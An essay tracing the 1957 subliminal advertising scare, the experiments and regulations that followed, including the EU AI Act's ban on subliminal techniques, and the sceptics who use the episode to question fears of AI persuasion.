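# Subliminal advertising scares as a precedent for doubting fears of AI persuasion

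## What did James Vicary claim in 1957, and was any of it true?

Subliminal advertising means showing people a commercial message too briefly or faintly for them to notice, in the hope that it will still sway them. The idea became famous in September 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary announced that flashing words on a cinema screen had led audiences to buy more popcorn and Coca-Cola. Vicary had no sound evidence, but his announcement led to bans, and the fear returned in the 1970s with a run of popular books about images hidden in advertisements. Several writers now treat the episode as a reason to doubt warnings about AI persuasion, meaning text or conversation from AI systems that changes what people believe, feel or do. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what exactly failed in 1957, and popular retellings get much of that wrong.

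A message is subliminal if it is below the threshold of conscious perception, so that the person does not notice it. It is supraliminal if it is above that threshold, so that the person can notice it, whether or not they see its purpose. A jingle is supraliminal, and so is a branded can on a film character's table, however subtly it is placed. Advertising people already used both words in 1957. The threshold differs from person to person and shifts with the brightness of the picture, so no single duration is subliminal for everyone. In *Subliminal Projection* (1957), a column for the trade magazine Broadcasting, the advertising executive Walter Weir doubted that viewers would take in words shown over a film about Mount Everest, because the white background would hide them.

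Psychologists had known since the late nineteenth century that people can respond to things they do not report noticing. The effects are small and brief. Norman Dixon, a leading researcher on the subject quoted in Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, accepted these effects but had not seen a "shred of valid published evidence" that anyone could use them for brainwashing or mind control. Vicary claimed a larger effect, in which thousands of people got up and spent money.

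Many Americans were ready to believe Vicary's claim. The Korean War had ended four years earlier, and Anthony Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, recalls that people often talked about brainwashing. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H-bomb*, reviewed press coverage from the time and attributed the depth of the fear to a paranoid intellectual climate in the United States.

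Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestseller of 1957, contributed to the same mood. Packard, a journalist, attacked motivation research, in which consultants borrowed from psychoanalysis to find buying motives that customers could not state. For example, Messaris (2013) reports in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* that one consultant told Chrysler that American men saw a car as a kind of wife or a kind of mistress. According to *The Subliminal*, a later history of the affair, Packard profiled Vicary as a motivation researcher and described his studies of how often people blink.

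Packard's book could not have described the claims Vicary made at his press conference, because it came out months earlier. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* wrongly says the book describes them in detail, and Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* wrongly says it presents Vicary's ideas. Rogers and Smith, in *Public Perceptions of Subliminal Advertising*, correctly say that Packard popularised the phrase "subthreshold effects" before Vicary's "subliminal advertising" appeared. Packard did repeat a 1956 London newspaper report about ice-cream advertisements flashed at a cinema in New Jersey, which may be an early version of Vicary's story or a different one.

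### The press conference and its numbers

Vicary spoke to reporters in New York on 12 September 1957 on behalf of a new firm, the Subliminal Projection Company. The Wall Street Journal published an account the next day, which Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine reprints. According to that account, several men had fitted a mechanism to the projector of a New Jersey cinema some months earlier. For six weeks, it flashed two slogans during the films about every five seconds, one urging the audience to eat popcorn and the other to drink Coca-Cola. Over those weeks, 45,699 people came to the cinema, and sales rose above their usual level by 18.1% for Coca-Cola and 57.7% for popcorn. The reporter hedged these claims with "reportedly" and "it is claimed".

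TIME printed the same two percentages later that year. Many later accounts, including Messaris's, put the popcorn figure at 57.5%, which does not match these earliest reports. The discrepancy is minor but typical of how the story has been retold. The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* swaps the two products, giving Coca-Cola the larger increase.

Reports of the flash's length vary more. TIME gave about one three-thousandth of a second, a third of a millisecond, and so did a film engineers' journal, in the news pages that carried SMPTE's *83d Convention Papers* in December 1957. Scientific American gives three milliseconds, nine times as long, which looks like a misreading of the fraction. Stuart Rogers, a critic discussed below, wrote of one sixty-thousandth of a second. The early figure is the one to use. Nobody could have spliced so short a flash into the film because, as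 Messaris points out, an ordinary film frame lasts a twenty-fourth of a second. Vicary needed a tachistoscope, a separate device that projects very short images onto a screen. Television was harder still, and the engineers' journal raised the question of how anyone could broadcast a flash of that length when the electron beam in a television set took a hundred times as long to draw one picture.

Sources place the cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, and ADText's *"Subliminal" Advertising* (2013), a teaching text, calls it the Lee Theatre. Most versions give the film as *Picnic*, but Messaris notes that it was identified only later, and the Wall Street Journal had written of Hollywood's newest "epics", in the plural. Most accounts date the test to the summer of 1957 and some to 1956. The Journal's "some months ago" fits 1957 better but doesn't rule out 1956.

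Vicary's claimed audience of 45,699 people in six weeks works out to about 1,090 a day at a suburban cinema. The historian Charles Acland, whose book Messaris reviews, suspects the number was a "wild estimate".

### What a valid test would have needed

Even if sales did rise, the flashes may not have been the cause. Popcorn and drink sales at a cinema depend on the weather, the film, the size of the crowd and the number of children in it. "Usual sales" could mean sales in the previous month or in the same weeks a year earlier, and sales would be higher in a hot July than in a cool May even without the flashes. A good test would show the same film throughout and flash the messages at a random half of the screenings. The other half would get nonsense syllables, so that any flicker was the same for everyone. Counter staff would not know which screenings had the messages. The researchers would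 use till records to calculate sales per ticket, and ask a sample of viewers whether they had noticed anything.

Vicary named no comparison group, released no sales records and published no method, citing a confidential patent as the reason. Without the sales figures, readers couldn't tell whether the percentage rise he claimed meant 40 more boxes of popcorn or 4,000. Scientific American's *Don't Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (August 1958) reported that three University of Michigan psychologists had dismissed the theatre test as vague and uncontrolled in The American Psychologist.

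### How the claim fell apart

Vicary's best chance to convince officials came on 13 January 1958, when the company demonstrated the technique in Washington to some members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. Vicary wanted permission to use it on television, where the three big networks had already barred it. Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958) gives a first-hand account. The device flashed "Eat popcorn" for a twentieth of a second every five seconds, and afterwards "fight polio". The company ran the demonstration once for the officials and once for the press, for about four minutes each time, and no observer saw a flash.

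The flashes shown to the officials lasted a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as those Vicary had claimed for Fort Lee, and nobody measured whether the audience wanted popcorn. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history of the scare by the 4A's, the advertising agencies' association, quotes a trade magazine's joke that the officials had gone to see something invisible, had not seen it, and seemed satisfied. One senator said he thought he wanted a hot dog. Vicary also proposed that broadcasters show the message openly first and announce the flashes before and after each programme, which would make the process "ethical". These warnings might also have made the flashes useless. Wolfgang Stroebe, a psychologist who later ran some of the best-known experiments on the subject, advised the BBC that subliminal messages do not work on people who know about them.

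Later that year, Canada's national broadcaster, the CBC, ran a public test in which it flashed a message 352 times during a programme, telling viewers to telephone. The Varsity's *Explain my brain subliminal persuasion* (2009) gives the words as "phone now", and The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* gives them as "telephone now". Calls did not rise, and viewers who tried to guess the message guessed wrong. This was not a controlled experiment either, and a television set could not have reproduced the Fort Lee flash. But an effect large enough to raise popcorn sales by more than half should have produced some extra calls.

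Vicary did no better when the president of the Psychological Corporation, a testing company, challenged him to repeat the experiment. Sales did not increase, according to Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?*.

Later writers attribute two incompatible statements to the cinema manager. According to the BBC, the manager told Motion Picture Daily that the experiment had had no impact, which implies that one took place. But Stuart Rogers reported, in an exposé in a public relations journal in the winter of 1992–93, that the manager had denied that any such test took place. Rogers had been a psychology student on Long Island when the news broke, and his professors had taught Vicary's result with enthusiasm.

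Vicary gave his own account in a 1962 interview with the trade paper Advertising Age. By then the company had dissolved and he was working for the business-information firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to The Straight Dope, he called the invention a "gimmick". Discover quotes him as saying that the amount of data he had gathered was "too small to be meaningful". The BBC reports that he also conceded he had not done enough research to go public, and that he regretted the whole business.

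Many writers have since reported this as a confession of fraud. Pratkanis, 4A's and Live Science all say Vicary admitted that he made up the results. His quoted words are weaker, because having too little data to mean anything still implies having some. The stronger claim, that no test ever took place, rests mainly on Rogers's report. The implausible attendance figure, the absence of records, and Vicary's habit, mentioned by 4A's, of changing his story under questioning lend it some support. But a small trial with no meaningful result seems to fit the manager's earlier remark and Vicary's own words somewhat better than pure invention. Nobody has produced a document that would settle the question, but the sales figures are worthless as evidence either way.

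### What experiments on flashed messages found

A worthless test does not prove that the technique fails. Other people had to find that out, and they took several decades over it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled experiments that measured choice, such as which brand a person picked. It could not include Vicary's study, which lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect size. Nine articles yielded 23 effects. Trappey expressed each one as *d*, the difference between the exposed group and the comparison group in standard deviations. The combined *d* was 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07, which means subliminal advertising had almost no effect on choice in these experiments.

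The figure that people usually quote is a different one. Two of the 23 effects were strongly negative and out of line with the rest, so Trappey removed them and averaged again. The remaining 21 gave a *d* of 0.117, which converts to a correlation of *r* = .0585. A correlation of 0 would mean that exposure had no relation to choice, and 1 would mean that it decided the matter. To see what .0585 amounts to, take a product that half of all people choose, and show the hidden message to half of them. The expected shares are then

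exposed: 0.50 + .0585/2 = 52.9%
not exposed: 0.50 − .0585/2 = 47.1%

or roughly 53% against 47%. In two groups of a thousand, 529 people pick the product instead of 471. An advertiser would happily pay for that if it were dependable. It would still be a rise of about 12% in the number of buyers, nowhere near the 57.7% of the press conference.

Even the 12% is open to doubt. Both of the deleted results counted against subliminal advertising, so deleting them raised the average. They came from a 1987 study that tested sexual images hidden in product photographs and did not use flashes. Ten of the 23 effects come from a single 1981 experiment with 106 participants, but the calculation treats them as separate findings, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

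Laboratory work on perception also cast doubt on Vicary's claim. Anthony Greenwald's group at the University of Washington found that unnoticed words had a reproducible influence. But the university's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) reports that the influence of a single word disappeared in about a tenth of a second, and that two-word messages such as "eat popcorn" were too complex for unconscious processing. The university presented this as confirmation that Vicary's claim was a hoax. It is better evidence that the method could not have worked as described than that nobody tried it. The press release also gives a different location for the cinema, a drive-in at Fort Dix.

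Sceptics can be too dismissive, though. Nicholas Epley and colleagues, writing for the Center for Inquiry (1999), argued that subliminal influence was less far-fetched than many doubters supposed. The best-known positive result comes from *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006), which used Lipton Ice, an iced tea that people found thirst-quenching but seldom picked first. Volunteers did an attention task on a computer while the screen flashed the brand name for 23 milliseconds at a time. A control group got nonsense syllables. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. Flashing the brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

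For the second experiment, the team gave some volunteers salt to make them thirsty. One of the researchers reports in Scientific American that more than 80% of the thirsty people who saw the flashes chose the iced tea, against 30% of the thirsty people who did not. That gap of 50 percentage points is far larger than Trappey's six. According to the same article, about half of the people who were not thirsty chose the tea after the flashes, against 20% without them. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only thirsty people responded, unless the groups were so small that a gap of 30 points could be chance.

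Later studies narrowed the conditions further. In 2011 members of the same group found the effect only in thirsty people who liked the iced tea but did not drink it regularly. It did not appear in people whose favourite drink was already the iced tea, which may be why earlier experiments with Coca-Cola had failed. *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade* (Smarandescu and Shimp, 2015), by an independent team, reported that flashing a brand name could get thirsty people to choose that brand in a simulated shop. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the study with 15 minutes between the flashes and the choice. Most of Vicary's supposed customers would have had to remember the message for longer than that, unless they left during the film to buy something.

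The BBC tried the Dutch method on an audience in 2015, with Stroebe's guidance. The 98 volunteers ate crisps to make them thirsty and watched a three-minute clip from a spy drama. Half saw a version that flashed the word "Lipton" for 10 milliseconds every five seconds, about 36 times in all. All the volunteers then chose between Lipton Iced Tea and mineral water, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. The programme's makers offered several excuses, including that many volunteers said they weren't thirsty.

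The BBC test's small size matters more than the crisps. With about 49 people in each group and a product that half of them would choose anyway, a gap would have to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The test could therefore have detected an effect of about 50 points, like the one in the laboratory, if the audience had been thirsty enough, but it had almost no chance of detecting a six-point effect. Detecting a six-point effect reliably would take over 1,100 people in each group, and the largest experiment in Trappey's collection had 425 participants in total.

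Other priming research also gives reason for caution about the Lipton Ice experiments. Priming is the idea that brief exposure to a word changes what a person does next. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the field's most famous claim, that words about old age change how people behave, and finds that independent preregistered studies, in which researchers fix their analysis before they collect data, largely failed to repeat past effects. Brand names and thirst are a different case, and Smarandescu and Shimp's partial success is some evidence of an effect. Still, the 80% figure deserves less trust than the modest claim that a flashed brand name can sometimes influence a thirsty person who is about to choose a drink.

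An advertiser would want to know whether that nudge is any stronger than the effect of the same message in plain view. Messaris observes that researchers have tested hidden messages only against no message. The nearest evidence comes from product placement in a video game, where obvious placements were easier to remember and did not make the brand less appealing. In December 1957, before the Washington demonstration, Weir had already argued that a weak impulse would cost an advertiser exactly as much to project as a strong one.

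## How did the scare lead to bans, and why did Wilson Bryan Key revive it?

Officials and broadcasters began responding to Vicary's announcement within weeks, long before anyone had tested his claim. In the United States they mostly issued warnings and promises, though later writers often call the result a ban on subliminal advertising. Congress never passed a law against the practice. The broadcasters wrote a rule for themselves, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at first only advised caution.

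### The response in 1957 and 1958

Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine Saturday Review, led the attack in October 1957 with an editorial called "Smudging the Subconscious". Brannon and Brock, in *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, quote his fear that the device might "break into the deepest and most private parts of the human mind". Cousins suggested attaching the invention to the next nuclear bomb to be tested.

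Representative William Dawson, a Utah Republican, took up the matter in Congress the same month. Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares* quotes his warning that the technique would be "made to order" for a totalitarian government. Cousins reasoned that if a flash could make people want popcorn, it could do much worse, and Dawson called the method frightening if it succeeded. Both arguments depended on the technique working, and neither man had any evidence of that beyond Vicary's word.

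About 20 members of Congress wrote to the FCC, and its chairman, John Doerfer, replied in early November. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) summarised his letter. Doerfer wrote that the FCC was investigating but that the law forbade it to censor programmes. It could review a station's general conduct, including its advertising, when the station's licence came up for renewal. Doerfer doubted that the FCC had complete jurisdiction over hidden messages.

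Doerfer also mentioned trade reports that television had already used the technique, and Dawson demanded an immediate injunction. The magazine Broadcasting checked and reported that no television station had done so. Two weeks later, its article *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that a station in Bangor, Maine, had been flashing "WRITE W-TWO" about every 11 seconds for two months. The station showed the message during only half of its film programmes, to see whether those programmes brought in more letters, a comparison that Vicary's test lacked. The station's president could not yet tell whether the message had any effect.

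Broadcasters acted faster than the regulator. In November 1957 their national association asked its 300 member stations not to use subliminal messages while it studied the question. The memo, which Elliston quotes, focused on how the public would react to advertising that people could not consciously accept or reject. Television Digest (1957) reported that all three networks had banned the "hidden sell", each under its own company policy. In 1958 the association made its request permanent by revising its code. Kramer (1981), in *Judicial Recognition and Control of New Media Techniques*, quotes the new wording, which covered any attempt to convey information by "transmitting messages below the threshold of normal awareness". Because this was an industry code, a station that broke it risked only its standing in the association. The association gave up the code in 1983, after an antitrust case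 about other parts of it.

In 1957 the FCC issued a public notice advising broadcasters that "caution in using the new technique" would show a proper regard for the public interest, but the notice did not prohibit the technique. Dawson pressed for stronger action for months and failed. Television Digest (1958) mentioned a bill to outlaw subliminal techniques, but Congress did not enact one.

Britain's ban on subliminal advertising on commercial television rested on a law passed three years before Vicary's press conference. A Welsh and West Country television company had broadcast a "keep watching" sign, which it said was plainly visible. On 5 November 1958, a member of Parliament asked the minister responsible, Ernest Marples, about subliminal advertising. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, Marples replied that it would break the first paragraph of the Second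 Schedule to the Television Act of 1954. That paragraph required advertisements to be clearly recognisable as advertisements, which an invisible one cannot be. Parliament later added an express rule against influencing viewers without their awareness, now in the Communications Act 2003.

Australia is harder to classify. Vokey reports in *Subliminal Messages* that Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising outright, but he does not name the Australian measure. By the 2000s, the Australian commercial television industry's code of practice, which the country's regulator registers, contained the rule in wording very close to that of the American code of 1958.

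### A board game and the FCC notice of 1974

Many accounts conflate the FCC's 1957 inquiry with a second notice it issued in 1974. TIME, for example, reported in 1978 that subliminal techniques had been against FCC policy since 1957. Vokey writes that the FCC immediately ruled that a station could lose its licence, but concedes in a footnote that the FCC adopted no such regulation.

The second notice followed a television commercial for a children's memory game called Hūsker Dū?. Shortly before Christmas 1973, several stations ran a version that flashed the words "GET IT". Some viewers evidently noticed, because both the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission received complaints. According to Schiller's 1982–83 law review article, *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, the company selling the game blamed an "exuberant but misguided young man" at a production house in Minneapolis.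 The company withdrew the commercial voluntarily.

On 24 January 1974 the FCC declared in a public notice that broadcasts using subliminal techniques were "contrary to the public interest". It reasoned that the techniques were meant to deceive, so it did not need to settle whether they worked.

Kramer describes this notice as a response to viewers' complaints. Kramer and Schiller both trace those complaints to the commercial, even though both rely heavily on Wilson Bryan Key, who sometimes gets the credit for the notice. Key's first book on hidden advertising, published in 1973, may have made viewers more willing to complain.

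The notice was a statement of policy with no specific penalty, but a station that ignored it could expect trouble renewing its licence. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that the Code of Federal Regulations still listed the notice in January 2025, alongside a 1977 information bulletin. Canada's regulator went further and dealt with subliminal devices in its binding television regulations.

The FCC has used its policy sparingly. In 1978 it made an exception for a station, reportedly in Wichita, Kansas, that wanted to flash a message to a murderer. Schiller gives the words as "CONTACT THE CHIEF" and Vokey as "Give yourself up". The murderer did not comply. In 1987 the FCC admonished a Dallas radio station over hidden messages in an anti-smoking programme. In 2000 a Republican campaign commercial showed the word "RATS" for a fraction of a second while attacking Al Gore's health policy.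 The FCC questioned the stations that had carried it but closed the matter the next year without a penalty. No station appears to have lost its licence over a subliminal message.

### Key and the hidden image

Key taught communications at the University of Western Ontario and had worked in journalism, advertising and market research. In the 2005 conversations published as *Interview with Wilson Bryan Key*, he traced his discovery to an Esquire illustration that he happened to see upside down while lecturing. A bookend on a shelf behind a poet looked to him like an erect penis. Within three months he had a two-foot pile of examples, and he then got his students to join the search. He said his books had sold about 8.5 million copies in total.

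Key claimed to find "embeds", words or images hidden in the artwork of advertisements. Vicary's method needed a special projector and a cinema audience, but any reader could look for embeds in ordinary magazines, which probably made Key's books much more appealing.

The best-known example in *Subliminal Seduction* (1973) is a gin advertisement in which Key saw the letters S, E and X in the ice cubes. He showed it to more than a thousand people and reported that 62% described feelings such as excitement or romance. He did not show a matching group the same picture with plain ice cubes, so a glamorous photograph of a cold drink might have produced the same answers.

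*Media Sexploitation* (1976) applied the theory to politics. Schiller quotes its claim that every sizeable election campaign in the United States and Canada had used embeds for at least 25 years, with "SEX" etched into the lines of candidates' faces. *The Clam-Plate Orgy* (1980) is named after a picture of fried clams on a restaurant placemat, in which Key saw an orgy that included a donkey.

Key's explanation of embeds was roughly that agencies paid artists to hide images of sex or death in advertisements because these disturb people more than anything else. In his account, the unconscious takes in the whole picture almost instantly, while the conscious mind defends itself by failing to notice the disturbing part, so the viewer never judges it. The emotion remains, attaches itself to the product, and later influences what the person buys. Key claimed that this perception took less than a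 millisecond, but Vokey points out that he offered no evidence for that speed and that nerve cells do not work that fast. Vokey also objects that an image Key and his readers can see when they look is hardly subliminal. Someone leafing through a magazine may still miss it, but that is an ordinary matter of attention.

Finding letters in the ice shows only that the picture can be read that way. To show that someone put them there, a reader would need something like the artist's instructions, an earlier version of the artwork, or a group of people who picked out the same letters without prompting. People easily find shapes in the irregular edges of ice, smoke and fried clams. Key knew this, and used to have his students lie on the lawn and look at the clouds. He told an interviewer that they saw an astonishing amount of filth, all of it made up. He insisted that advertisements were different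 because somebody had paid a clever artist to make them.

Even a real embed might do nothing for sales. Schiller reports that Warner Brothers acknowledged putting death masks into *The Exorcist*, and Vokey describes a cartoon series whose makers slipped in single-frame jokes. These examples show that hidden images exist, but not that they affect the audience. Key replied that companies spend millions of dollars on an advertisement and drop it within weeks if it fails, so the ones they run for years must work. Perhaps they do, but a successful whisky advertisement also has a brand name, a good photograph and a large budget, and its success does not show which of these mattered.

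Key's own studies have the same problem. In one, students looked at an advertisement for four types of rum, and 80% preferred the one that, according to Key, had "u buy" printed backwards on it. Vokey notes that this rum also came in a larger bottle, was darker than the others, was the only one in a brandy glass and had "extra special" on its label. Dozens of Vokey's colleagues and students could not find the backward phrase. In another study, 95% of male students remembered a Playboy advertisement a month later. Key attributed this to hidden sexual imagery, but the advertisement also openly showed a naked woman.

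### Experiments on embeds

John Vokey and Don Read ran a better test in 1985. They made three sets of slides from holiday photographs. They embedded the word "sex" three or four times in each picture in the first set, embedded a three-letter nonsense syllable in the second, and left the third unaltered. People viewed equal numbers of each and then took a recognition test. Key's theory predicted better memory for the first set. Brannon and Brock report that the word made no difference, either straight away or in a second test two days later. The word was hidden in the way Key's theory required, since none of the viewers had noticed it but they could see it once someone pointed it out.

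This experiment measured memory, not buying. The 1987 study of hidden sexual images that Trappey set aside tested brand choice, and its result also counted against Key. One result in Key's favour comes from 1985, when William Kilbourne and two colleagues compared real magazine advertisements with versions that had the alleged embeds removed. People rated a whisky advertisement more highly with its embed, but not a cigarette advertisement. This falls far short of the mass manipulation that Key described, but it is a reason not to say that embeds can never have any effect.

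The advertising industry denied using subliminal messages. The 4A's ran a newspaper advertisement joking that readers had spent the years since 1957 hunting for "the breasts in these ice cubes". A 1994 survey of advertising practitioners, clients and media specialists concluded that nobody used subliminal advertising. Anyone who did use it would have had good reason to deny it, so the survey is weak evidence by itself.

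### Courts, tapes and public belief

Some lawyers treated subliminal persuasion as proven. Schiller called it "ubiquitous" and argued that legislators need not wait for definitive evidence of harm before banning it. Kramer proposed a new legal wrong, a "subliminal tort", arguing that hidden messages violate a person's autonomy. Kramer cited a department store chain that played inaudible messages about honesty. The chain claimed to have cut theft by 37% and saved $600,000 in nine months, but these figures, like Vicary's popcorn figure, were self-reported.

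A campaign group that shared Key's concerns petitioned the federal bureau in charge of alcohol, and in 1984 the bureau prohibited subliminal techniques in alcohol advertising. Unlike the FCC's notice, the regulation was binding. But its definition of subliminal techniques covers images or sounds "of a very brief nature", which fits Vicary's flashes much better than letters in a still photograph of ice.

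In 1990 a Nevada court heard a lawsuit against the heavy metal band Judas Priest and CBS Records. In December 1985, two young men had spent an afternoon drinking and listening to the band, then attempted suicide together, and one had died. Their families alleged that one song contained the hidden words "Do it". Key advised the families' lawyers. Vokey, an expert for the defence, recalls that Key testified before the trial that the word "sex" was baked into both sides of Ritz crackers, and that the judge then refused to hear him at the trial. The judge ruled that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect subliminal messages, because listeners cannot reject what they do not notice. But he found for the band because nobody had proved that it put the words there on purpose. Brannon and Brock point out that this left open whether such a message could contribute to a suicide, and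 one psychologist had told the court that it could. The families also alleged backward messages, but Vokey and Read had tested messages of that kind and found no effect on listeners.

In May 1958, within nine months of Vicary's press conference, a survey found that 41% of respondents had heard of subliminal advertising (Elliston gives about 42%). Half of those who had heard of it saw nothing unethical in it, and 69% said they would watch a programme that they knew contained hidden messages. Ralph Haber, the Yale researcher who ran the survey, concluded that ordinary people were less frightened than the "more intellectual writers". By the early 1980s, a survey found that 81% had heard of it. Over 68% of those, or about 55% of everyone asked, thought that it helped to sell products, though there was almost no published evidence that it did.

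Brannon and Brock suggest that belief in subliminal advertising is convenient because it lets someone who regrets a purchase, or who cannot give up cigarettes, blame a hidden message. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, but it can be tested. If they are right, the belief should be strongest about products that disappoint or harm people.

The evidence is better on why people vouch for subliminal products they have tried. Vokey puts the American market for subliminal self-help tapes at $50 million a year, and describes an experiment in which volunteers used one every day for five weeks. Some tapes were supposed to improve memory and others self-esteem, but half of the volunteers got a tape with the wrong instructions. Neither kind improved anything, but the volunteers believed that their memory or self-esteem had improved, depending on which instructions they had received.

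### The European Union's rule on AI

The fear of hidden messages also shaped the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques. Legislators added the manipulative and deceptive ones, which extended the rule to messages people can consciously perceive.

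Using such a technique breaks the rule only if the system has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

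The Commission's guidelines on the prohibition, published in February 2025, do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the text. Their examples of subliminal techniques include words flashed too quickly for viewers to register, sounds masked by other sounds, and images hidden inside other images, which are essentially what Key called embeds. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it can be undone. The ban does not cover ordinary persuasion that is open about its purpose, but it could cover a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to swindle someone.

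The harm condition makes Article 5(1)(a) narrower than the older rules. European broadcasting law forbids subliminal techniques in television commercials even if they harm no one, much as the FCC objected to them whether or not they worked. A soft-drink slogan flashed during a television commercial would break that law even if it sold nothing. An AI system that inserted the same slogan into a video would probably not break Article 5(1)(a), because at worst a few people would buy a drink.

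## How do Vinsel, Mercier and other sceptics use such scares against claims of AI mind control?

Before chatbots became popular, sceptics mostly used the subliminal scare to answer warnings about social media. The most influential warning came from the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) quotes her definition of surveillance capitalism, in which companies claim "human experience as free raw material for translation into behavioral data". They use the data to predict what people will do and, in Zuboff's account, to change it through "means of behavioral modification". Hafermalz (2021), reviewing the book, writes that free will is at stake. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff also presents surveillance capitalism as "epistemic inequality", roughly meaning that the companies know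 far more about people than people know about them, which could be true even if the companies were bad at persuading anyone.

According to Törnberg's *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* (2025), the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) took Zuboff's idea to 38 million viewers. Loeb's *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* lists the goals the film attributes to social media companies: to keep users coming back, get them to recruit others, and get better at showing them the right advertisement. A hostile review from the Hoover Institution quotes a former Facebook manager in the film saying "We're just zombies and they want us to look at more ads". The reviewer complains that the film never explains what harm the advertisements do.

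The fears raised by Zuboff and in the film were mainly about how companies select posts and target advertisements, whereas AI persuasion depends on what an AI system itself writes. The boldest forecast about it came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which sells such systems. In October 2023 he posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

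Two months later OpenAI published a safety framework that made persuasion one of four dangers to measure in its models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting on its own. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address the risk in other ways, such as its rules on how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This policy change is not evidence about how persuasive the models are.

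Other people share the worry. In the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), the historian of science Rebecca Lemov argues that elements of Cold War mind control survive in cults, social media and AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion.

### Vinsel on hype and its critics

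Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw reproduces the central passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel says that company founders and publicity offices claim a new technology will transform society, and some critics then keep "the picture of extraordinary change" but replace the promised benefits with dangers. He compares this to covering start-ups' press releases "with hellscapes". He argues that academics do it too, and that they have won large grants since at least the 1990s to study the risks of one "emerging" technology after another.

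Sellers gain as well, because a warning that a product controls minds also implies to investors and advertisers that it works. Belshaw connects Vinsel's idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging" a mind-control ray to investors. The education researcher Neil Selwyn discusses a later Vinsel essay in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, and notes that critics who write about a hyped technology quickly attract citations, book contracts and research money. Vinsel complains in that essay that fashionable topics draw attention away from ordinary technologies that are hurting people now.

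Vinsel applied the argument to generative AI in 2023, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. The article discusses Altman's claim that AI will eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined, alongside an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Vinsel writes that the two sides disagree about almost everything but share "feverish visions" far removed from what businesses could reliably do with the tools. The tools have improved enormously since then, so that judgement has held up less well than his advice to ask "What is the evidence?" before asking how a technology might evolve.

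The events of 1957 fit this pattern closely. Vicary was selling a service, and Cousins and Dawson believed his claims about its power and called it a menace. According to History News Network, the market rewarded such claims, since people who bought advertising wanted proof that it worked, "or at least the appearance thereof". It quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt as saying that the idea of human manipulability had become one of the chief wares on sale in the market of opinion.

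Key's *Subliminal Seduction* also illustrates the argument, but less neatly. Key took the advertising industry's general boast, that it can make people buy things, and turned it into an accusation. As proof that embeds worked, he cited how much companies spent on advertisements, so he was relying on the customers' faith in the product. He also profited from his books, which by his own count sold in the millions. But nobody was selling embeds, whereas Vicary was openly selling his flashes. Key's book is therefore a better example of a critic inflating an industry's power and profiting from it than of a critic repeating a sales pitch.

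Törnberg applies a similar argument to social media, with more evidence. He writes that critics of the platforms have often taken the companies' claims "at face value", and that investors hear the threat critics describe as a promise of future profits. He cites research suggesting that the companies' data about people is often wrong, that nobody sees most online advertisements, and that the ones people do see may not significantly affect sales. But he does not conclude that the companies are harmless. Investors' belief in the companies' power brings them far more money than Vicary's story brought him, and they can use it to buy real power. For example, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash spent $200 million to win a California ballot measure that exempted them from a labour law.

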